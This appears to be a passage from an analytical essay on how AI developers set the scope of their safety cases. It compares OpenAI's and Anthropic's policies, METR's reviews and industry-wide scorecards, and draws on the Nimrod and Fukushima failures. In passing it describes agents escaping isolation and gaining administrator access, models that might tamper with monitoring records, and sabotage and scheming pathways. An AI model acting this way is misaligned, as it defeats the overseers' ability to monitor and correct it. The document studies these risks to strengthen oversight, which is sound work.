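*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to have a link to an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room checks whether each job may continue and can stop its output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks requests by default. These controls enforce the requirement for an approved safety case, but they cannot correct one that covers the wrong scenarios.

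OpenAI also brought in four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is examining four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Apollo has six people and four months for the work. It can explain how OpenAI's redactions limit its conclusions, which would help readers judge how much of a claim it could check.

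OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026. In September it was still working on a framework to codify the new practices. Its existing legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is only a partial substitute, because OpenAI applies it to internal models only in some cases. For now, OpenAI can apparently change its training guidelines without changing either framework.

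The UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially because dangers now emerge during development. It offered to help develop best practice but did not seek to impose requirements.

### When a rival takes fewer precautions

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards because of what a rival does. If another developer releases or develops a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm the situation rigorously, and three conditions apply:

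- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

Anthropic's policy requires a pause at the automated research threshold only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it has a significant lead, or strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level has contained the risk. Without such evidence, the policy does not require a pause, so it treats uncertainty in the opposite way from the other company's clause.

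| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the clause affects | The level of safeguards for a tracked danger | Whether Anthropic must delay development |
| If evidence about rivals is unclear | The existing safeguards stay | The clause requires no delay |
| Check on relying on rivals' conduct | Public acknowledgement and the other two conditions | Approval of the Risk Report by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if rivals are a main reason for continuing |

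OpenAI's policy handles uncertainty more safely, because companies often know little about one another's unreleased models and safeguards. Under Anthropic's clause, the company has no duty to delay if it lacks this information, although it could still choose to wait.

The main objection to such clauses is that they let developers lower their standards together. Suppose three developers have models with similar dangerous capabilities and score 90, 80 and 20 on a 100-point scale of protection. If the first two had OpenAI's clause, the third condition would allow both to drop to 21, because each could still truthfully claim to be more careful than the worst developer.

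The first condition is supposed to prevent this, but a developer could argue that dropping to 21 adds little risk when attackers can already use the model at 20. That argument depends on the weakest developer staying careless. If that developer fixed its safeguards and moved up to 85, the other two would become the easiest options for attackers. OpenAI's clause sets no deadline for restoring the stronger protections.

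A rival's conduct can also affect ordinary decisions under OpenAI's framework, even if OpenAI does not invoke this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not apply the three conditions to that judgement, so OpenAI could give some weight to a rival's weak safeguards without publicly announcing an adjustment. A safety case should therefore state how much its conclusion depends on that baseline.

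Defenders of lowering safeguards after a rival's release can argue that strict safeguards on one model do little good if attackers can use an equally capable model without them. A careful company that stops developing AI may also lose its influence over how others develop it. This is a serious argument for sharing standards, but it does not show that a company should lower its own safeguards. Its model may still be better at some steps of an attack, and an attacker can use two models together.

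OpenAI's pause in August also shows that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. The need to compete for staff can therefore give a company a reason to be cautious, even if moving faster would help it win customers. But OpenAI paused after a serious incident, so its decision does not show that a company would pause because of a forecast.

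On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers adopt common thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis, notes that OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to cross it. Shared rules would address the objection better than a marginal-risk clause if an outside body could enforce them. Without enforcement, each company would still have to decide what to do when another broke the rules.

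### Building a safety case that responds to change

A developer can prepare for incidents and rivals' releases by deciding in advance which changes would reopen its safety case. Cârlan and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. They note that engineers in other industries usually complete a safety case before deployment, and that revising it afterwards takes costly manual work. Their system partly automates the revision.

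It combines two ideas from work on self-driving cars. The first is a checkable safety argument, written in a structured form so that software can test whether its claims still match the current system. The second is a safety performance indicator, a measurement that is tied to a particular claim and has a set limit. If the measurement crosses the limit, the developer has to reconsider that claim and any conclusion that depends on it.

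For example, take again the claim that a chatbot cannot raise technical non-experts to a cybersecurity apprentice's level, where non-experts solve 30 percent of the hacking exercises with the chatbot and apprentices solve 40 percent without it. The developer attaches an indicator to each of three claims:

| Claim | Indicator | When the claim reopens |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with the model remain below an apprentice's level | A monthly repeat of the exercises with the best public tools | They solve 35 percent or more |
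| The original tests used the strongest public tools | Comparisons with newly released tools | A new tool produces better results |
| Monitoring can catch large-scale misuse | Staged attacks against the monitoring system | It catches fewer than 90 percent |

Then someone releases a free program that connects to the chatbot, breaks an attack into steps and retries the ones that fail. The model has not changed, but non-experts who use the program solve 45 percent of the exercises. The first two claims are now false, so the developer can no longer use them to argue that the chatbot is safe. The claim about monitoring may still hold, so the developer does not have to redo the whole safety case. It could restrict automated access while it retests the model, then base a new argument on safeguards if the higher score persists.

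The model would not have crossed a new capability threshold by itself, so a developer that reviewed its safety case only when it released a new model would miss the change. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its framework, treating any single capability test as a lower bound on what people may later achieve. It promises to monitor new techniques and reassess its tests "as needed". An indicator would make that promise more precise by specifying which result requires a reassessment.

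The developer needs to set the limit with some care, because a score can reach it by chance. If the true success rate is still 30 percent, a monthly test with 200 independent attempts would produce a score of 35 percent or more about 7 percent of the time. With ten independent indicators, each with this error rate, the developer would get at least one false alarm in about half of all months. A higher limit would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real change. The developer could instead use the alarm to start a larger test, and restrict access in the meantime if the possible harm were severe.

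Indicators would have helped OpenAI in May. If its safety case had claimed that isolated agents could not communicate, the note on 12 May would have prompted a review 60 days before the break-in. An automatic link between the observation and the decision to continue testing would also have helped, because the team that noticed the activity was not the one that handled the outage in July.

But a developer can attach an indicator only to a claim it has thought to make. Limited use of a model can reveal dangers that the developer didn't expect and so didn't test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees' use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The first users still faced the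 undiscovered risk, so a developer should start with few users and restrict what the model can reach.

Developers also have to protect the measurements from the models. In July, the agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems. Agents with such access might alter the records an indicator relies on. OpenAI's September guidelines call for tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and a dynamic safety case for a model with strong hacking skills would need at least that protection.

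The same method can limit the damage from a marginal-risk clause. If a developer lowers its safeguards because a rival's model is unprotected, it should record that lack of protection as an assumption and check it regularly. Once the rival protects its model, the assumption is false, and the developer should have to justify its weaker safeguards again or restore the old ones.

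## Is a developer's own policy a sound basis for the scope of its safety case?

An indicator can only reopen a claim that is already in the safety case, and developers base most of those claims on the dangers listed in their own policies. No developer can promise that its policy covers every serious danger, so a safety case scoped this way may miss some. The approach could still be reasonable, depending on how much risk the policies leave out and whether anyone has a better method.

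### What a developer gains from a list written in advance

A list of threat scenarios written before a model exists is harder to tailor in that model's favour. A team that chose its scenarios after seeing the test results could leave out those where the model did badly. If the company has already published the list in its policy, it has to change the policy before dropping a scenario, and outsiders can compare the two versions.

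xAI's experience shows how far this protection goes. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report, the company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final framework, which xAI published in August, no longer had those thresholds. The draft didn't stop the release, but because xAI had published it, everyone could see what the company had removed.

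A fixed list also lets a developer compare models. If one model raises novices' success rate on a laboratory task by 12 percentage points and its successor raises it by 30, the developer has some evidence of a trend. It would learn much less if it had chosen a different scenario for each model.

Basing the scope on the policy also lets a developer concentrate its specialists on a few dangers. Forty specialists can study four dangers in teams of ten, but with 40 dangers each would work alone, and nobody could run a long laboratory trial.

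A list also gives a regulator something to enforce, because a regulator can more easily prove that a company skipped a promised test than that it failed to think of a danger. California can penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

These are good reasons to have a list, but they don't show that the developer should write it, because a list from a regulator or a standards body would have the same advantages. The case for the developer's list is that the company knows its unreleased models better than anyone else, can change the list within days, and has already written one.

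### How much an omitted scenario matters

Suppose a model could cause harm in three ways, with annual risks of 2, 1 and 5 units. The numbers are invented, and a unit could be any measure of expected harm. The developer's policy names only the first two scenarios, and its safeguards cut the risk from each by 80 percent.

| Scenario | Risk before safeguards | Named in the policy? | Risk after safeguards |
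|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Yes | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | Yes | 0.2 |
| C | 5 | No | 5 |
| Total | 8 | | 5.6 |

The developer can truthfully report that it has cut the risk within its scope from 3 units to 0.6, but total risk has fallen only 30 percent, from 8 units to 5.6. Perfect safeguards against scenarios A and B would remove only another 0.6 units, the same amount as cutting the risk from scenario C by 12 percent.

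The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because some safeguards also work against dangers that nobody had in mind. If the monitoring built for A and B also cut C by half, the total would be 3.1. If C carried a risk of 0.1 instead of 5, leaving it out would hardly matter. How much an incomplete list matters therefore depends on the size of the omitted risk, but a developer that treats its policy as the full scope of its safety case never has to estimate that risk.

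Suppose the developer considers a total risk of 1 unit acceptable, and the scenarios its policy covers contribute 0.6 units. The total is acceptable only if all the risks outside the policy add up to less than 0.4 units. The claim that they do needs evidence, like any other claim in a safety case.

### The developer judges itself

A company that writes the list of risks, runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough has a financial interest in the outcome of each step. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how far OpenAI's April 2025 framework constrains the company. They used a method from the study of how objects shape people's behaviour to distinguish what the document allows, encourages, requests and demands.

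One analysis of OpenAI's framework finds that it requests some evaluations but requires none. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides how much money and staff the work gets. He can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse his decisions, but the framework doesn't oblige it to.

Coggins and colleagues also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts risks from the research literature into 24 categories. They found that OpenAI gives low priority to evaluating 21 of them. Even within the category for weapons and cyberattacks, the company doesn't commit to testing whether a model helps with lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

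Some of this criticism is too strong. The 24 categories include environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, which few people would expect in a safety case about sudden catastrophe, and a count of categories doesn't measure how much risk each one carries. Coggins and colleagues treat the framework as "nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no voluntary document could require anything. They also describe the chief executive as co-leading the board's safety committee, but this description is based on a post from 2024 and is probably out of date. They are right, however, in their main point that one executive can accept a risk that the company's own advisers consider too high.

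Defenders of self-assessment can reply that outsiders know too little to write a better list of threat scenarios, and that a company can correct its own bias by inviting outsiders to check its work. Anthropic has invited such checks several times, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in October 2025, a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and, in spring 2026, the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report. It agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion each time, but several of its criticisms were about scope.

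For the pilot, Anthropic divided sabotage into nine pathways, such as planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that a low risk on all nine would mean a low risk of sabotage overall. The report on Opus 4.6 listed eight pathways, omitting the one about leaks that sabotage the developer, and METR accepted that list too.

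METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) did object to a missing assumption. In the pilot report, Anthropic had stated that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. The new report left this out of its section on when the conclusion would apply to later models. If a rival with weaker safeguards used Claude for its own research, the model might have better opportunities for sabotage there than at Anthropic, and Anthropic's internal controls would not help.

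The gaps in the section on automated research were larger. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in important fields. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the model could not do this but was "uncertain" whether that was enough to call the risk low. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early warning for fields such as biology, without arguing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first.

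METR also criticized the evidence. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who thought the chance was 40 percent would have chosen it. Five people initially gave more worrying answers, but Anthropic questioned them again and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted that as a "no".

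METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Such a record of public use is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but a developer doesn't have one when it decides whether to release a model.

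METR's review improved the reports. METR raised six significant issues with an earlier draft of the pilot, and three remained in its published review. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic's revisions to the Opus 4.6 report led METR to withdraw two significant issues and six minor ones.

METR was mostly judging an argument whose subject Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic could also veto publication of both 2026 reviews, a power that METR wants future arrangements to exclude. For its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic outside assessments of how developers use AI internally.

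An outside reviewer that chooses its own questions is a much better check on scope than one that assesses the company's answers. Anthropic's oversight trust can request a review of a Risk Report, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one for the August edition, and thinks it should at least do so next time.

### When compliance takes the place of safety

A developer can meet every requirement in its policy and still release a dangerous model. According to Constantin, Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that its models may significantly help people who want to make novel weapons, but concluded that the models do not meet its threshold. Since May, that threshold has covered only models that can stand in for scarce experts. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only that the models were below the threshold would not learn that they might help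 people make such weapons.

A safety case can fail badly when the people writing it mainly want to finish it, as the British armed forces learned from the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died.

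In the Nimrod Review, published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that escaping fuel had most likely ignited on a very hot pipe. He found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The people responsible assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified" without making this clear to its customer. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly.

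The comparison with AI is weak in some ways. The pipe and the fuel system appeared in engineering drawings, and a competent engineer could have traced how one endangered the other. No such drawings exist for a large language model's abilities. The Nimrod team also had decades of flying records, while an AI developer may have only a few months of experience with a model before replacing it.

The Nimrod example also counts against critics of policy-set scope. The people who prepared the aircraft's safety case were supposed to search for its particular hazards rather than copy them from a general company policy, and they searched badly. Replacing the policy list with a fresh analysis for each model would therefore achieve little if the developer's staff had already decided that the model was safe.

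A developer can guard against this by making risk the subject of its top claim and using compliance as one piece of support. Anthropic partly does so by rating the overall level of risk as well as reporting on its thresholds. It also disclosed the uplift, which compliance alone did not require. But the policy still sets the minimum that each report must cover, and staff facing a release date may not go far beyond it.

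### When the list falls behind events

Nuclear engineers design a plant to withstand a specified set of accidents and natural disasters, called the design basis. In the 1960s the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached locally. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011 the tsunami reached about 14 to 15 metres, flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, and left the plant unable to cool its reactors, three of which melted down.

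In 2002 a government body warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers used that assumption to calculate a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The company asked for more study and built no new defences against such a wave.

An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament found in 2012 that TEPCO and the nuclear regulator had both known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the Fukushima Daiichi plant could cut off all its power. The commission called the 2011 accident man-made and blamed the close relationship between the company, the regulator and the government.

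TEPCO revised its design basis twice, but neither revision covered an earthquake like the one that led to the Fukushima accident, so a promise to review a list regularly would not have been enough. AI developers could make the same mistake by adjusting the thresholds for novices and biological weapons every year without asking whether another danger has become larger.

The analogy has limits here too, because attackers, unlike a tsunami, look for the weakest safeguard. TEPCO could calculate a wave height from geology, whereas an AI developer usually has no comparable way to work out how large an unlisted danger is. But AI companies can change a policy or restrict a model in days, while TEPCO would have needed years to build a higher wall, so slow revision is harder to excuse in AI.

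*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI's first framework did not cover "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. OpenAI's most advanced public model was GPT-4 when it published the framework in December 2023, but within about a year its newer models were showing signs of scheming. The July 2026 break-in is a later example of such a gap, because OpenAI had considered a model escaping its controls but not hundreds of agents doing so together.

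Developers can answer that nobody can list a danger before thinking of it, and that they add new dangers as evidence appears. This is fair if they are looking for new dangers, but their published policies give little reason to believe they have committed to doing so.

### How well the policies identify risks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A criterion scores 0 percent if the policy never mentions it, 25 percent if the policy partly addresses it, and 100 percent if the policy meets it to the highest standard. One researcher gave each criterion its first score, and others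 checked that score against the rest.

| Company | Overall score | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. It would score three times the median overall, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting practices that others already use. But it would still get less than half the available marks for identifying risks.

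The companies scored worst on unknown dangers. Nine of the twelve scored zero on whether they commit to looking for new kinds of risk through open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of harms, and the other three scored 10 percent. OpenAI used to do better. In its first framework, it promised a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Meta scored 50 percent for its process for finding new dangers after release and 75 percent for how it would add them to its risk models. But that process starts only when a model can help carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so it could miss a model that helps with only a few important steps.

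Companies also say little about why they exclude certain risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10 percent for explaining their exclusions. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but don't explain why the risks they left out don't meet them. No company publishes an estimate of how likely and how severe each of its scenarios is, so a reader can't tell whether an omitted risk is small or large.

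Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, so a firm could score well on empty promises or badly because its good procedures were private. They checked whether a policy describes a process but didn't assess the quality of that process. SaferAI also helped write G42's policy, which came third overall with 24 percent. Other rankings differ. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the written policies, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5.

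The study also covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the gaps nearly all the companies share. All twelve scored zero or 10 percent on looking for unknown risks, which would be hard to explain by the judgement of a few scorers.

### When the wording lets almost any case pass

If a policy forbids "meaningful" uplift without defining the word, the developer can choose a definition that suits its results. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for setting numerical thresholds. All of them scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept.

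Some developers have loosened the wording of their policies over time. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind described a threshold for AI research as a substantial acceleration over the rates of 2020 to 2024, with a doubling as an example. Version 3.0 dropped the doubling and the dates, and referred only to "historical rates". A model that made research 1.8 times as fast would have been close to the old example, but nobody could say how close it would be to the new threshold. In its final framework, xAI changed "would" to "may" in many of its promises and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

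Imprecise wording can be honest, because the science is young and a falsely precise number could mislead more than a vague word. A safety case can also supply the missing detail later. But a developer loses the main advantage of writing the list in advance if it decides what "meaningful" means after seeing the test results. It could keep that advantage by defining the word before testing begins.

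Vague wording also weakens the link to enforcement, because a regulator can hardly punish a company for breaking a promise to act "as appropriate".

### Other ways to set the scope

Alternatively, developers could start afresh with each system and look for everything that could go wrong. Safety engineers in other industries do this, and AI companies would score higher on the criteria that Stelling and colleagues use if they added open-ended testing. Developers can use this method to find a danger specific to one model, such as an unusual combination of modest skills.

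The main drawback of studying every scenario is the labour. For cyberattacks alone, Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, which makes 700 combinations with ten methods and ten kinds of target. At two days of expert work each, a full study would take 1,400 working days, or more than six specialists for a year, and companies now release several models a year. Developers would therefore have to study a sample, which again raises the question of who should choose it.

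Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes replacing each company's thresholds with a common catalogue of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something more dangerous. For example, a model cannot copy itself to another company's servers unless it can get into them. Developers could negotiate a first version through the Frontier Model Forum, and standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization could then bring in governments and academics.

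A shared list would stop a company from deciding on its own to drop a danger, and it would make safety cases comparable across companies. But negotiations take time, and members may settle on what the least willing of them will accept. A shared list could also spread a mistake, because every company could miss the same danger. If twelve companies write separate lists, one of them may include a danger that the others missed, as Meta did with experts who want help to make a known weapon at scale.

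Britain's offshore rules rely on a regulator's list of risks, as do the EU Code and California's law in part. Coggins and colleagues conclude that society can't rely on self-regulation, though they don't propose a particular list. A regulator has no product to sell and can make its list binding. But it needs expert staff and access to private information, and a legislature may take years to change a definition. A regulator may also share a company's reluctance to act on a risk, as Japan's nuclear regulator did with the larger wave before the Fukushima accident.

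| Way to set the scope | Who proposes or uses it | What it does well | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's policy alone | Most AI developers | Quick to change and informed by unreleased models | A conflict of interest, and no estimate of the omitted risk |
| Fresh hazard analysis for each system | Engineers in other industries; in part, Stelling and colleagues | Can find dangers particular to one model | Many specialists for every release |
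| Shared industry list | Pistillo | Comparable safety cases, and no quiet removals | Slow negotiation, and mistakes that every company shares |
| Regulator's list | Britain's offshore rules; in part, the EU and California | Binding, with no commercial interest | Expert public staff, and slow legal changes |
| Policy list plus a duty to search | The EU Code; in part, Pistillo | A stable minimum that can grow | A standing search team, and someone to check its work |

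The best of these options is to combine the policy's list with a duty to look for risks beyond it. The EU Code already requires its signatories to do this, though it lets them judge which of the other risks count. Pistillo usefully adds that developers should write safety cases at set points in a model's development and use what they learn to revise the policy, so that a danger found in one model would be on the list for the next.

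This approach keeps the benefits of a list written in advance, because the developer can add scenarios for a particular model but can't remove any. It is also practical. Five people spending four weeks on each model would put in 100 working days between them per model, a fourteenth of the time for the full cyber study above. They couldn't examine everything, but they could look for the dangers most likely to be large.

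The search could become a formality, as it did for the Nimrod. The people who search should therefore not be those who want to release the model, and an outside reviewer should be able to add scenarios that the developer must answer. OpenAI's dissent reports come close to this for training runs, but OpenAI's own employees write them. METR's experience suggests that a reviewer would use this power well. Anthropic had based its argument on full automation alone, and METR noticed that research could accelerate dangerously before that point.

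No search will find every danger, so the developer should also reserve part of its acceptable risk for those it has missed. If it accepts a total risk of 1 unit, it might allow 0.6 for the scenarios in its policy and reserve 0.4, with a larger reserve for a model whose abilities are new and a smaller one for a model much like its predecessors. The size of the reserve would be a guess at first, but reviewers could argue about it, and each incident outside the policy's scenarios would be evidence that it was too small.
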